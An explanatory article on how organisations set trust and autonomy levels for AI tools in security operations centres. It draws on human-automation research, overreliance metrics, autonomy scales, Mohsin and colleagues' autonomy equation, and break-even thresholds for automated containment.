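# Deciding how far to trust AI in an organisation's own cybersecurity work

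## Security operations and what it means to rely on AI in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools an organisation uses to watch its computers, networks and accounts for attacks and respond to them. Much of the team's work is judging alerts, the short notices that security software produces when something looks wrong. There are usually more alerts than people can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study that found a load of 4,484 alerts a day, 67% of which overloaded analysts ignored. Reviewing all of them at ten minutes each would take about 93 eight-hour shifts.

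SOCs have long used software to reduce this flow. AI now also takes over parts of the judgement. It sorts alerts, pieces together what happened and, in some organisations, locks an account or cuts a machine off the network before anyone has looked. The organisation has to decide which of these jobs to hand over and how closely to check the results. That decision depends on how accurate the AI is and on what people do with its output, which researchers were studying in cockpits and process plants well before language models existed.

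### One login, from log entry to recovery

Suppose someone signs in to a payroll clerk's account at 03:12 on a Tuesday with the correct password, from a country where the company has no staff. The login service logs the account, time, network address and device. Nobody reads the entry at the time, and the security team can read it later only if it had already decided to collect such records and keep them long enough. Mohsin and colleagues point out that missing or faulty logs can hide an attacker's movement from one machine to the next.

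The log line goes to a security information and event management system (SIEM), in effect a search engine for logs. It gathers records from many sources, puts them into a common format and compares them with rules. One rule flags any successful login from a country where the account has never been used before. The clerk's login matches, so the SIEM raises an alert. The engineer who wrote the rule had to decide how unusual a login must be to justify an analyst's time, weighing the risk of giving analysts too many alerts against the risk of missing an intruder.

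The next step is alert triage, which means deciding which alerts are real, which are urgent and which can be closed. An analyst opens the alert and looks for an innocent explanation. The clerk may be on holiday, or may be using a service that routes traffic through another country. The innocent explanation is usually right, but the exact share of false alarms is uncertain. Mohsin and colleagues cite different studies that put it at up to 80% and up to 99%. Here the analyst finds no leave in the calendar and sees a device that the clerk has never used, so she opens an incident. If she had closed the alert, the SOC might have heard nothing more until money went missing.

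During the investigation she has to work out how far the intruder got. She searches the SIEM for everything the account has done since 03:12 and finds a new rule that forwards the clerk's mail to an outside address. She then turns to endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each laptop and server that records what programs do there and can isolate the machine. (Extended detection and response, or XDR, combines those records with others from the network and the cloud.) The clerk's laptop looks clean, which suggests a stolen password rather than an infected machine. She has to decide how widely to set the scope of the incident, because setting it too narrowly leaves the intruder a second way in.

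Containment is any action that stops an attack from spreading, such as disabling the account and ending its open sessions. The analyst can do this by hand or start a playbook, a prepared sequence of steps with conditions attached. A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform carries out the playbook across the login service, the mail system and the endpoint software. She has to decide whether the evidence justifies the disruption. Because it is the week of the payroll run, locking the clerk out may delay everyone's salary, but waiting gives the intruder time to change the bank details.

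Recovery undoes the damage. The team resets the password, registers a new second login factor, deletes the forwarding rule and checks the payroll records against a clean copy. Someone then decides that the account is safe to reopen. When the incident is closed, the time it was open counts towards the mean time to resolution, which is the average across incidents.

### Three kinds of AI

AI can enter at every one of these steps, but the label covers software of quite different sorts.

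Statistical detectors have been in SOCs the longest. They learn from past records what is normal for an account, a machine or part of a network, and score each departure from it. The hour, the country and the device would each raise the score of the clerk's login. Unlike fixed rules, these detectors do not require an engineer to foresee the pattern. But most unusual behaviour is harmless, and according to Mohsin and colleagues, early detectors were poor at telling harmless behaviour from threats and so added to the pile of alerts.

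Language-model assistants answer questions using a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce text of its own. The analyst asks in ordinary words what else the account did that night, and the assistant writes the log search, summarises the results or explains an unfamiliar command. Mohsin and colleagues built one such assistant, the AI-Avatar, from a ChatGPT-based model with a document store and a map of linked security facts, and ran it in a simulated SOC with its own SIEM and firewalls. An assistant changes nothing on the network, but its errors are written fluently, so a summary that leaves out the mail-forwarding rule reads as smoothly as a complete one.

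An agent is a language model with tools and permission to use them. If asked to investigate a payroll clerk's login, it plans a search, runs it, reads the result, picks the next step and, where its permissions allow, disables the account. Unlike a playbook, which runs steps that a person wrote in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it goes. A mistaken conclusion can therefore lock the clerk out before anyone has reviewed it. An organisation can keep the work manual, have the agent advise, let it act only with approval, or let it act independently and audit its actions afterwards.

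One product may contain all three. If it does, the team can't usefully say whether it trusts the product without specifying which part and for which job.

### Trust, reliance and the gap between them

Trust is a person's or an organisation's belief that a system will do a given task well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, or letting it act, whatever one believes about it. This distinction draws heavily on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on pilots, drivers, plant operators and others who work with machines. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they describe how beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, which in this case is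 reliance.

Trust in an AI tool does not fully determine whether an analyst relies on it. Lee and See list workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and the operator's confidence in her own skill as other influences on the intention to rely on it. A shortage of time or a wrong setting can then prevent her from acting on that intention. An analyst with 300 alerts waiting may therefore doubt the AI's "close" verdicts but accept them because most of the queue would otherwise go unread. Her colleague may think the tool excellent and still redo its work by hand because he has even more confidence in his own skill.

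Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that someone may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) brings together earlier studies in which people accepted advice despite reservations about its source. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their own reliance on an AI system, and the researchers compared the ratings with how often each person followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Attitudes matter, then, but a SOC that surveys its analysts about their tools will learn rather little about what they do on a night shift.

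The remedy also depends on the reason for the gap. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) separates three errors. An operator may not notice that there is a choice between the machine and manual work, may misjudge which is better, or may knowingly choose the worse one. Training in what the AI can and cannot do addresses the misjudgement. It doesn't help an analyst who knows she should check but doesn't have time, because what she needs is a shorter queue.

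### What it takes for trust to be calibrated

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They also require resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse, and specificity, which is how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular time. An analyst whose trust in an assistant is right on average may still believe its guess at the attacker's identity as readily as its summary of a log. Her trust in a detector may also stay the same after the company changes its login service, even though the detector's model of normal behaviour is now out of date.

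In the experiments that Lee and See review, people's trust depended most on a machine's worst behaviour, not its average performance. A small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one, and people went on using faulty automation if they knew of the fault beforehand. Some of these studies found that trust fell sharply below a certain level of reliability, but estimates of that level ranged from 90% down to 60%, and Lee and See conclude that no single figure holds across systems. This makes it difficult to write one accuracy threshold into a policy.

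Trust and distrust also reinforce themselves. Operators leave a distrusted tool switched off, so they never see it improve, while they watch a trusted one less, and their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See explain that people can observe a system that gathers information while they do their own work, but they can observe one that takes actions only by letting it act. A detector can therefore build a track record alongside the analysts, but an agent that contains attacks can do so only if the team first has it propose actions without the power to carry them out, and compares the proposals with what the analysts did.

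Parasuraman and Riley (1997) provide the standard terms for describing reliance on automation and how it goes wrong. *Use* is the operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off. *Misuse* is overreliance, which can lead to failures of monitoring and biased decisions (the term does not refer here to criminals' use of AI). *Disuse* is the neglect of automation that would have helped. They argue that its usual cause is false alarms, which often occur because whoever set the alarm ignored the base rate, that is, how rare the condition is. SOCs are badly exposed to this problem because intrusions make up so small a share of all logins that even a careful detector can produce mostly false alarms. Analysts who have closed 50 false alarms in a row will be slow to take the next alert seriously. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet, Dawe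 and colleagues (2001) report that research has often found both misuse and disuse, so a SOC cannot assume that it faces only one of them.

Parasuraman and Riley's remaining term, *abuse*, applies to designers and managers. They commit it when they automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with the automation, who are left to do whatever the machine does not. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which makes whoever arranged an analyst's work partly responsible for her bad habits.

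### Four cases and two rates

An AI's verdict on an alert can be right or wrong, and the analyst can follow or reject it. In a hypothetical example, an AI recommends "close" or "escalate" for each of 200 login alerts, and a later investigation establishes which recommendations were right.

| | Analyst follows | Analyst rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 162 (appropriate reliance) | 18 (underreliance) | 180 |
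| AI wrong | 12 (overreliance) | 8 (appropriate rejection) | 20 |

Each failure has its own rate, taken over the cases in which it could have occurred:

- Overreliance rate = wrong verdicts followed ÷ all wrong verdicts = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%.
- Underreliance rate = right verdicts rejected ÷ all right verdicts = 18 ÷ 180 = 10%.

Neither rate appears in the figures that a SOC would most naturally collect. The analyst agreed with the AI on 174 of 200 alerts, or 87%, but that figure doesn't show whether she agreed on the right ones. With only two possible verdicts, her final decisions were correct on 170 alerts, or 85%, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. An analyst who accepted every AI verdict would therefore have been more accurate than she was, with an overreliance rate of 100%. Accuracy was nonetheless the most widely used measure in Raees and Papangelis' review. Of the 22 experiments, 16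 reported accuracy, 13 reported overreliance and eight reported underreliance.

The table does not show whether the AI changed the analyst's mind. She may have followed a wrong verdict because it swayed her, or because she would have made the same mistake by herself. To tell these apart, an experimenter asks for her own judgement first, then shows her the advice and lets her revise. Studies that use this method, including *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), compute two further measures using only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at the start. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switched to the AI's answer, as a share of the cases where she began wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer, as a share of the cases where she began right and the advice was wrong.

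Suppose our analyst's first judgement was wrong on 30 of the 180 alerts where the AI was right, and she switched on 12 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. On the 20 alerts where the AI was wrong, she was right at first on 14 and kept her judgement on eight, so her relative self-reliance is 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. She gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one six times. On the other six alerts where she followed a wrong verdict, she had already made the same error before seeing the advice. Her accuracy before the advice was 164 out of 200, or 82%, so the AI did help her, though by less than it could have. A SOC whose tool displays its verdict next to the alert has no record of the analyst's first judgement, so it can calculate only the simpler pair of rates.

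Published overreliance rates depend on the denominator used. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and in 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Overreliance was therefore around 60%. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, reports 1.7%. The tasks were different, but so were the denominators. The 1.7% is a share of all the occasions on which the humans began with a correct answer, and the advice may also have been correct on many of those. Calculated that way, the 60% rate for the analyst above becomes 6 ÷ 164, or under 4%.

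*AI, Take the Wheel* also reports that teams missed correct help on 3.9% of opportunities overall, but on 64.5% when one AI had confirmed their own wrong answer. This is relevant to SOCs with several AI tools, because two tools that read the same log can easily make the same mistake, and an analyst who has made it too has little reason to look further.

These percentages may not apply to working analysts, since 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. The definitions still apply, but a SOC will have to collect its own numbers by reinvestigating a sample of past alerts, including closed ones.

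### One verdict and a whole class of work

An analyst handling a single alert, such as the payroll login, can check the device and the calendar and reject the AI's verdict. An organisation that lets the AI close every low-scoring login alert accepts thousands of verdicts in advance, and no one will review them individually. The details of the payroll login don't help it decide whether to do this. It needs to know how often the AI errs across the whole class of alerts, where the errors fall, how much damage a wrong action could do before someone stops it (the blast radius), and whether anyone can undo the action faster than the damage spreads (its reversibility).

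The two judgements can differ. An analyst may be right to accept a verdict she has checked, even if the organisation would be foolish to let the tool run unsupervised. The reverse is also possible. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) defines overreliance as following an AI that does worse than the person would have done unaided. For the 67% of alerts that nobody opens, there is no human answer to compare with. A mediocre AI may well be better than leaving those alerts unread, even if analysts who look closely at its verdicts have good reason to distrust them.

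Delegating work to AI also shifts responsibility. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. Both were the same controller. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when participants thought their partner was a machine. One possible explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a human colleague but bear it alone with a machine. In a SOC, a manager often makes the decision to delegate, while an analyst who had no say in it answers the phone when the payroll run fails. This arrangement is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation.

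Delegation also empties the four-case table's column for rejected verdicts. When the AI acts alone, underreliance disappears, and every wrong verdict takes effect and stands until an audit finds it. In the example, delegating the 200 alerts would cut wrong decisions from 30 to 20. But suppose that five of the AI's 20 errors were real intrusions marked for closure, and that the analyst had caught four of them. Delegation would then avoid 18 needless rejections, which mostly waste time, but leave four more intruders whom nobody is looking for. If the organisation knew that the dangerous errors involved payroll and administrator accounts, it might still delegate alerts on ordinary accounts and keep the others for its analysts.

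## Levels of AI autonomy in security work

An organisation can divide security work by account, for example by keeping payroll alerts for its analysts and letting an AI close the rest. It can also divide the work on a single alert. Collecting the records, interpreting them, choosing a response and carrying it out are different jobs, and an AI may be good at some and poor at others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) turned this division into a general framework in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They argue that the choice matters because automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them.

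### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

The framework has four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each to a different degree, so one SOC can have several levels of automation. In the payroll login example, the SIEM gathers the records without help, so acquisition is almost fully automatic. A detector scores the login as unusual, and an assistant suggests disabling the account, but the analyst makes the decision and disables the account herself.

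Parasuraman and colleagues based their degrees of automation on a ten-step scale by Sheridan and Verplank. On the lowest step the person does everything, and on the highest the computer acts and ignores the person. Two steps near the middle are easy to confuse. On one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. On the next, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. A playbook that disables an account after two minutes unless someone objects is on the second of these steps, even if its screen has an "approve" button. If the analyst is busy with another incident and doesn't respond, the account is disabled without her approval.

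### Five levels, from manual to independent

Scales made for security work usually have fewer levels. Mohsin and colleagues adapted SAE J3016, a standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, into a scale with five, numbered 0 to 4. These can be called manual, advisory, supervised, conditional and independent, names that make the person's role clearer.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | The payroll login |
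|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (0) | Nothing | Investigates, decides and acts | The analyst finds the login and disables the account |
| Advisory (1) | Recommends | Takes every action | The AI suggests disabling the account, and the analyst does it |
| Supervised (2) | Acts after approval | Approves each action beforehand | The AI prepares the lockout and runs it when the analyst agrees |
| Conditional (3) | Acts within set limits | Handles exceptions | The AI locks ordinary accounts but refers payroll accounts to the analyst |
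| Independent (4) | Acts by itself | Audits afterwards | The AI locks the account, and the analyst reads about it in an audit |

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate each level with familiar tools. At Level 0, analysts read raw logs and block network addresses one at a time. At Level 1, a SIEM scores alerts by severity and recommends steps such as a password reset. At Level 3, the AI removes phishing emails from mailboxes and isolates infected machines, while analysts review its work periodically or step in when it flags something uncertain or new. At Level 4, the AI hunts for threats, contains ransomware, starts the recovery, writes the incident report and keeps updating its own detection models. These updates complicate any audit, because the AI is no longer quite the same system that was judged reliable enough for this level of autonomy.

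Their Level 2 is somewhat looser than "supervised" in the table. In their example, a SOAR platform starts isolating machines as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before isolating critical servers or privileged accounts. If ordinary laptops go offline without anyone's approval, the platform is conditional for laptops and supervised for servers, so a single level would not accurately describe the whole platform.

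Two of the steps between levels are much larger than the others. The first is from advisory to supervised, when the AI begins to act. An advisory system needs only permission to read, but a system that carries out lockouts needs credentials that can disable accounts, and anyone who deceives or hijacks it may be able to use them. The step also changes how the analyst catches mistakes. If she has to open the login service and look up the account herself, she has a chance to notice that the AI has named the wrong clerk, whereas under the supervised arrangement she has to spot that error in a lockout the AI has already prepared.

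A conditional system, unlike a supervised one, acts within set limits without waiting for approval. Suppose a change to the company's network makes 200 ordinary staff logins appear to come from abroad. A supervised system would send an analyst 200 lockout requests, and the analyst would probably become suspicious after the first few. A conditional system with no cap on lockouts would shut out all 200 people before anyone understood why. Whoever writes the limits has to foresee such cases, because no analyst will review the lockouts before they happen.

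The step from conditional to independent is smaller, because the AI already handles the routine cases alone. The difference is that it no longer refers exceptions to a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many policies and product descriptions describe the person's role in other terms. An analyst is in the loop if nothing takes effect until she acts or gives approval. She is on the loop if the AI proceeds by itself while she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if she learns what it did only afterwards. By these definitions, she is in the loop with advisory and supervised systems, on the loop with conditional systems, and out of the loop with independent systems.

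Writers use the terms inconsistently. Mohsin and colleagues class Level 2 as on-the-loop, although a Level 2 system waits for approval before taking critical actions. Their heading for Level 3 includes "human-in-the-loop", but they describe analysts supervising on the loop. A buyer therefore learns little from a promise to keep a human in the loop until the vendor explains whether the system waits for human approval before acting.

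Mohsin and colleagues see problems at both extremes. Full human control slows operations and wastes the AI's speed, while a system with no human involved can misclassify a threat without anyone noticing. The middle position, in which an analyst supervises the AI, has a timing problem. If the AI isolates a machine in under a second, an analyst watching the dashboard cannot stop it and can only reverse the action afterwards. That may be enough for a laptop, but it is less likely to be enough for a server that runs a hospital's appointments.

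A single scale of autonomy also fits poorly when Mohsin and colleagues apply it to the tiers of a SOC, from the Tier 1 analysts who watch alerts to the Tier 4 staff who govern policy. In their ransomware example, AI autonomy rises with seniority: Levels 0 to 2 for the first look at an alert, 2 to 3 for investigation and containment, and 3 to 4 for hunting the attacker across the network. Yet they also recommend low autonomy for investigating a zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix, and senior analysts do this sort of work. Rating each of the four classes of function separately removes most of the apparent contradiction. Acquisition and analysis can be highly automated, with the AI searching the whole network and forming hypotheses by itself, while a senior analyst makes every decision about what to do with the results.

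### Autonomy as an equation

Mohsin and colleagues also express autonomy (A) as a number from 0, fully manual, to 1, fully autonomous. It depends on the complexity of the task (C), its risk (R) and trust in the AI (T), all on the same scale from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂, each between 0 and 1, set how much complexity and risk count. Both reduce autonomy, and trust shrinks the reduction. Human involvement (H) is whatever remains:

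H = 1 − A

A third equation builds trust from the AI's explainability (E), its performance history (P) and its uncertainty (U), with three weights that add up to 1:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Suppose a manager uses these equations to decide whether an AI may lock the payroll clerk's account. She rates explainability at 0.6, performance at 0.5 and uncertainty at 0.6, and gives performance a weight of 0.5 and the other two 0.25 each. Trust is then 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.50. She rates the task's complexity at 0.4 and its risk during the week of the payroll run at 0.8. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.5, autonomy is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, and human involvement is 0.30.

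Mohsin and colleagues assign autonomy scores of about 0.2–0.4 to Level 1, 0.4–0.6 to Level 2, 0.7–0.8 to Level 3 and 0.9–1.0 to Level 4. At 0.70, an AI that the manager only half trusts could lock the account without asking. If she instead sets both weights to 1, which the definitions allow, autonomy drops to 0.40, on the border between recommending and acting with approval. The choice of weights therefore determines whether the AI has to ask, but Mohsin and colleagues give no values for them and no method for finding them. Some results also fall between levels, such as the autonomy of 0.85 that the original weights give when trust is 0.75.

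The form of the first equation has stranger consequences. If both weights are 1, an untrusted AI gets an off-scale autonomy of −1 for a task of maximum complexity and risk. Requiring the weights to add up to no more than 1 prevents this, but autonomy can then never be lower than trust, so an AI with a trust score of 0.5 gets an autonomy of at least 0.5 for every task, however dangerous. Full trust also removes the effect of risk, whatever the weights. An AI with a perfect trust score would have full autonomy to wipe a server, although many organisations would want a second opinion even if their best engineer proposed it.

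The equations leave out several things that matter to the decision. Risk is a single number, so it doesn't distinguish the harm of wrongly locking out a user from the harm of leaving an intruder in the account while someone decides what to do. It also doesn't distinguish an error that takes a minute to undo from a permanent one. Human involvement is simply what remains after subtracting autonomy, so a system with a good stop button and a clear display gets the same score as one with neither. That score doesn't measure effort either. Approving hundreds of actions may take an analyst more time than handling a conditional system's exceptions, even though the conditional system has the higher autonomy score.

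Mohsin and colleagues describe trust as the analyst's confidence in the AI, but the three components of T are mostly properties of the AI. This makes T closer to a rating of how much trust the system deserves than to the attitude that Lee and See describe. Because T is a sum, good explanations can make up for poor performance. With equal weights and the same uncertainty, a tool that scores 0.9 for explainability and 0.5 for performance gets the same T as one with the scores reversed, although most SOC managers would presumably prefer the one that performs better.

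The equations are still useful as a list of things to consider. Mohsin and colleagues use them this way to suggest typical ranges for three tasks: 0.8–1.0 for blocking a known malicious address, 0.4–0.7 for classifying phishing emails with human review, and 0.1–0.3 for investigating a zero-day exploit. They show no calculation behind these ranges, which look like sensible professional judgements.

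### What the seaport exercises tested

Mohsin and colleagues illustrate the framework with exercises on a simulated seaport, where 55 virtual machines represented offices, public websites, sensors and loading equipment. A red team of four attacked the port, and a blue team of ten defended it with help from the AI-Avatar, called CyberAlly in these exercises. The attackers tried to falsify depth readings for a 20-kilometre shipping channel, tamper with a conveyor belt that loads iron ore, and disrupt an autonomous train.

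CyberAlly started at Level 1, and the analysts checked everything it flagged. As it proved accurate on phishing emails and routine alerts, they moved it to Level 2 and, for some low-risk tasks, to Level 3. During the attack on the train, it isolated industrial controllers, the small computers that run the machinery. In other attacks it cut off machines and blocked addresses, and the analysts reversed some unintended blocks.

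The reported gains are large. False positives fell from 70% to 35%, investigation time fell from three hours to one, and mean time to respond fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. CyberAlly may well have saved the defenders much work, but Mohsin and colleagues describe no comparison team that worked without it or kept it at Level 1 throughout. The gains could therefore come from the assistant's advice, its growing autonomy, the analysts' practice or some mixture of these. The developers had also trained CyberAlly on two years of simulated incidents and on data from five such exercises, an advantage that an assistant new to a company's network would lack.

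The fall in false positives is hard to judge without a figure for missed attacks. A filter can halve false alarms by recognising harmless events better, or by closing more alerts of every kind. Mohsin and colleagues write that misclassifications were rare, but they do not say how many real attacks CyberAlly labelled harmless. They also give no values for explainability, uncertainty, complexity or risk during the exercises, so the equations remain untested. The exercises do show that a team can raise an AI's autonomy in stages, task by task, and still overrule it. Mohsin and colleagues expect real deployments to be harder, because companies differ in their tools and data and a model's performance can drift.

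### Roles as an alternative to levels

Another approach describes the AI's role in the team. In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues first listed 29 functions of a SOC, from choosing data sources to sharing intelligence about attackers. They classified each by the kind of thinking it needs, the attention it demands and the number of people who have to coordinate. Few functions needed only quick thinking, little attention and one person, the combination that suits automation best. Planning a response, for instance, requires slow thinking and close attention from several people at once.

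Yaich and colleagues considered the six levels used for cars and aircraft and found them too fine for this work. Security data are incomplete and attacks change, so the boundaries between levels are seldom clean, and the right amount of autonomy can vary between phases of the same task. They settled on four roles above the fully manual level:

- An assistant recommends, summarises and supplies context, and never acts independently (Levels 1–2).
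- An auto-pilot carries out scripted actions under stable conditions, usually in high-volume work of low importance (Levels 2–3).
- A companion reasons alongside the analyst on tasks that require interpretation (Levels 3–4).
- An operator makes decisions and acts on them within a constrained delegation, for example to contain an attack in real time (Level 4 and above).

The roles describe how the analyst and the AI spend their time together, which the five levels leave out. An auto-pilot leaves her free to do other work, while a companion needs her attention. But the roles are less clear as a guide to permissions. Level 2 in the role scheme includes carrying out predefined tasks under supervision, which is odd for an assistant that never acts independently. A companion also ranks above an auto-pilot, even though it may have less authority. A companion that helps the analyst reconstruct the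 payroll intrusion might not be allowed to touch the account, while a simple auto-pilot could lock it immediately.

How sophisticated a tool is and how much authority it has are separate matters. Yaich and colleagues note that intrusion prevention systems, an older kind of tool, can already isolate a machine under predefined conditions, which they count as Level 3. Such a system may follow a fixed rule and contain no language model.

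Yaich and colleagues also add a thirtieth function to their list, supervising the agents. At Tier 1 this may mean approving what an agent proposes, and at Tier 3 it means deciding how the whole set of agents fits together. Delegation therefore creates work as well as removing it, because someone has to challenge the agents' conclusions and tune their settings, and that person needs time on the rota. The framework has not yet been tested, and Yaich and colleagues leave building the agents and validating the framework in working SOCs to future research.

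### Three tools that the labels misdescribe

A level records what an AI may do, but it can be a poor guide to how the people working with it will behave. Replying to Kaber, a fellow automation researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators act in complex systems. They call the discrepancy between the models' predictions and real-life observations frustrating, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations towards the problems faced by designers of real operating environments. Three common arrangements in a SOC show how much a level's label can differ from what happens in practice.

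An assistant that summarises incidents seems to have the least autonomy, since it can't act and so sits at the advisory level, but it controls almost independently what the analyst sees. Suppose it reads 400 log entries about the payroll account and mentions 12. The analyst can question its reading of those 12, but she has no reason to think about the other 388, one of which records the new mail-forwarding rule. Nobody approved leaving that entry out. In the terms of Parasuraman and colleagues, action is manual while the filtering of information is close to fully automatic. A link to the full records changes this only if she has time to open it.

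Human approval is a weak control when the reviewer has too little time to check each request. Suppose a supervised agent sends one analyst 300 requests in an eight-hour shift. Even if she does nothing else, she has 96 seconds for each. A proper review taking ten minutes per request would require 50 hours. She will have to approve most requests on sight, so the agent will act almost independently despite being classed as supervised. It may even be less well controlled than an openly conditional system, for which someone would have had to write down which accounts the agent may lock and how many at a time. Nobody set such limits for the supervised agent because the analyst's review was supposed to limit its actions. Her approval works as a control only if she is reasonably likely to refuse a wrong request, and the number of approvals in the log doesn't show whether she is.

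The last arrangement is a tool that closes alerts but never contains threats. Closing an alert is still an action because it ends the investigation, though managers may regard the tool as safe because it cannot lock an account or take a server offline. Mohsin and colleagues put the automatic dismissal of false positives at Levels 2 and 3 and keep analysts involved in reviewing what the AI dismissed. Without that review, or with only an occasional audit, the tool is independent for the alerts it closes. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than a wrongful lockout, which the affected employee will soon report to the help desk.

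Product names don't show how autonomous a product is, because vendors use their own criteria for calling a product "autonomous". Even in research, the word covers different levels of human oversight. Mohsin and colleagues, for example, call a system "semi-autonomous" if it waits for approval of critical actions and "fully autonomous" if people only audit it. A buyer learns more by asking the vendor, for each action such as closing an alert or disabling an account, whether the product waits for a person's approval before the action takes effect.

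## Choosing a level for each action

A company has to set a level for each action its agent can take, based on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how often the agent makes one. Suppose the agent has permission to isolate any machine on the network, and it detects, with equal confidence, an intruder on the payroll clerk's laptop and another on the server that takes customers' payments. Isolating the laptop by mistake would stop one person from working until the help desk reconnected her, while isolating the server by mistake would stop the company from taking payments. The agent may be equally accurate on both machines, so rating it as a product would give the company no reason to treat them differently.

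### A break-even probability

The simplest rule compares the cost of acting wrongly with the cost of failing to act. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, L the loss that a right action averts, and C the cost of a wrong action. If the agent acts, the company avoids L with probability p and pays C with probability 1 − p. Acting is better than doing nothing when the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

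pL > (1 − p)C

Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(C + L) > C, and dividing by C + L gives the threshold:

p > C/(C + L)

Suppose stopping an intruder saves the company $50,000 on either machine. Wrongly isolating the laptop costs $2,000, so the threshold is 2,000 ÷ 52,000, or 3.8%. Wrongly isolating the payment server costs $400,000, so the threshold is 400,000 ÷ 450,000, or 88.9%. The company should therefore isolate the laptop even if 24 out of 25 such alarms are false, but isolate the server only if at least eight out of nine are right.

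L must be the cost of the attack minus the cost of the action. Isolating the payment server stops sales whether or not an intruder is there, so it costs the company $400,000 either way. L is therefore $50,000 only if the attack would have cost $450,000. If the attack would have cost only $50,000, no probability could justify isolating the server, because the isolation would do more damage than the intruder. A team that uses the full cost of the attack for L will set its thresholds too low, and the error can be very large for disruptive actions.

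The rule also covers only two choices, acting now or doing nothing. The agent can often ask an analyst, who may know more, but the attack continues while the analyst works out an answer. The rule also treats each decision separately, but locking out 200 people at once may do far more than 200 times the harm of one lockout, because they can't cover for one another. A company that one long outage could bankrupt has reason to require more certainty than a rule based on average costs would. And an attacker who learns the threshold may trigger it on purpose to make the agent shut down the company's own machines.

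### Where the probability comes from

Above all, the rule assumes that someone knows p. A detector's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of an intrusion. A language model's stated confidence of 90% is no more informative until someone has checked many such estimates against actual outcomes. For a typical alert, p is the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real threats.

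Precision can be very low even for a good detector. Suppose one login in 10,000 is an intruder's, and the detector flags 90% of intruders' logins and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million logins, it flags 90 of the 100 intruders' logins and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. For a flagged login, p is 90 ÷ 10,089, or about 0.9%, which is too low to justify isolating even the laptop.

More evidence can raise p. Suppose half of the flagged intruders also create a mail-forwarding rule that night, compared with one in 100 of the flagged harmless users. That leaves 45 intruders and about 100 harmless users with a new rule, so p rises to about 31%. An agent that checks for the rule before acting has enough evidence to isolate a laptop, but far too little to isolate the payment server.

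When the threshold is low, the decision can also be right even if the estimate is poor. If the agent estimates p at 31% and the true figure is 10%, isolating the laptop is still the right decision. Errors matter much more near the server's threshold. If the agent estimates p at 95%, isolating the server appears to save $27,500 on average, but if the true figure is 80%, it loses an average of $40,000.

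The formula shows whether to act. It doesn't settle who should decide, but it gives some guidance. When almost any plausible p is above the threshold, an analyst's second look will rarely change the decision, so the AI can reasonably act on its own within limits. When the decision depends on whether p is 80% or 95%, it is worth waiting for a person who can find out, unless the delay would do more harm than the answer would prevent.

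### The Security Autonomy Matrix

A company is unlikely to have reliable values of C, L and p for every action its AI might take. The Security Autonomy Matrix, a published template for security teams, relies on judgements that managers can make without those values. It is a table with one row for each workflow (a recurring piece of work, such as handling suspicious logins) in which a mistake by the AI would be damaging or hard to reverse. In each row, the team chooses a level, from manual to independent, for each of five classes of action.

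| Class | Examples | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching logs, opening mailboxes | Changes nothing, but may expose private data |
| Write | Disabling an account, isolating a machine | Disrupts work until someone notices and reverses it |
| Send | Emailing an employee or a customer | Puts out a message that nobody can recall |
| Spend | Buying cloud capacity, paying a reward | May use up a budget before anyone looks |
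| Delete | Purging mail, removing a firewall rule | May destroy something permanently |

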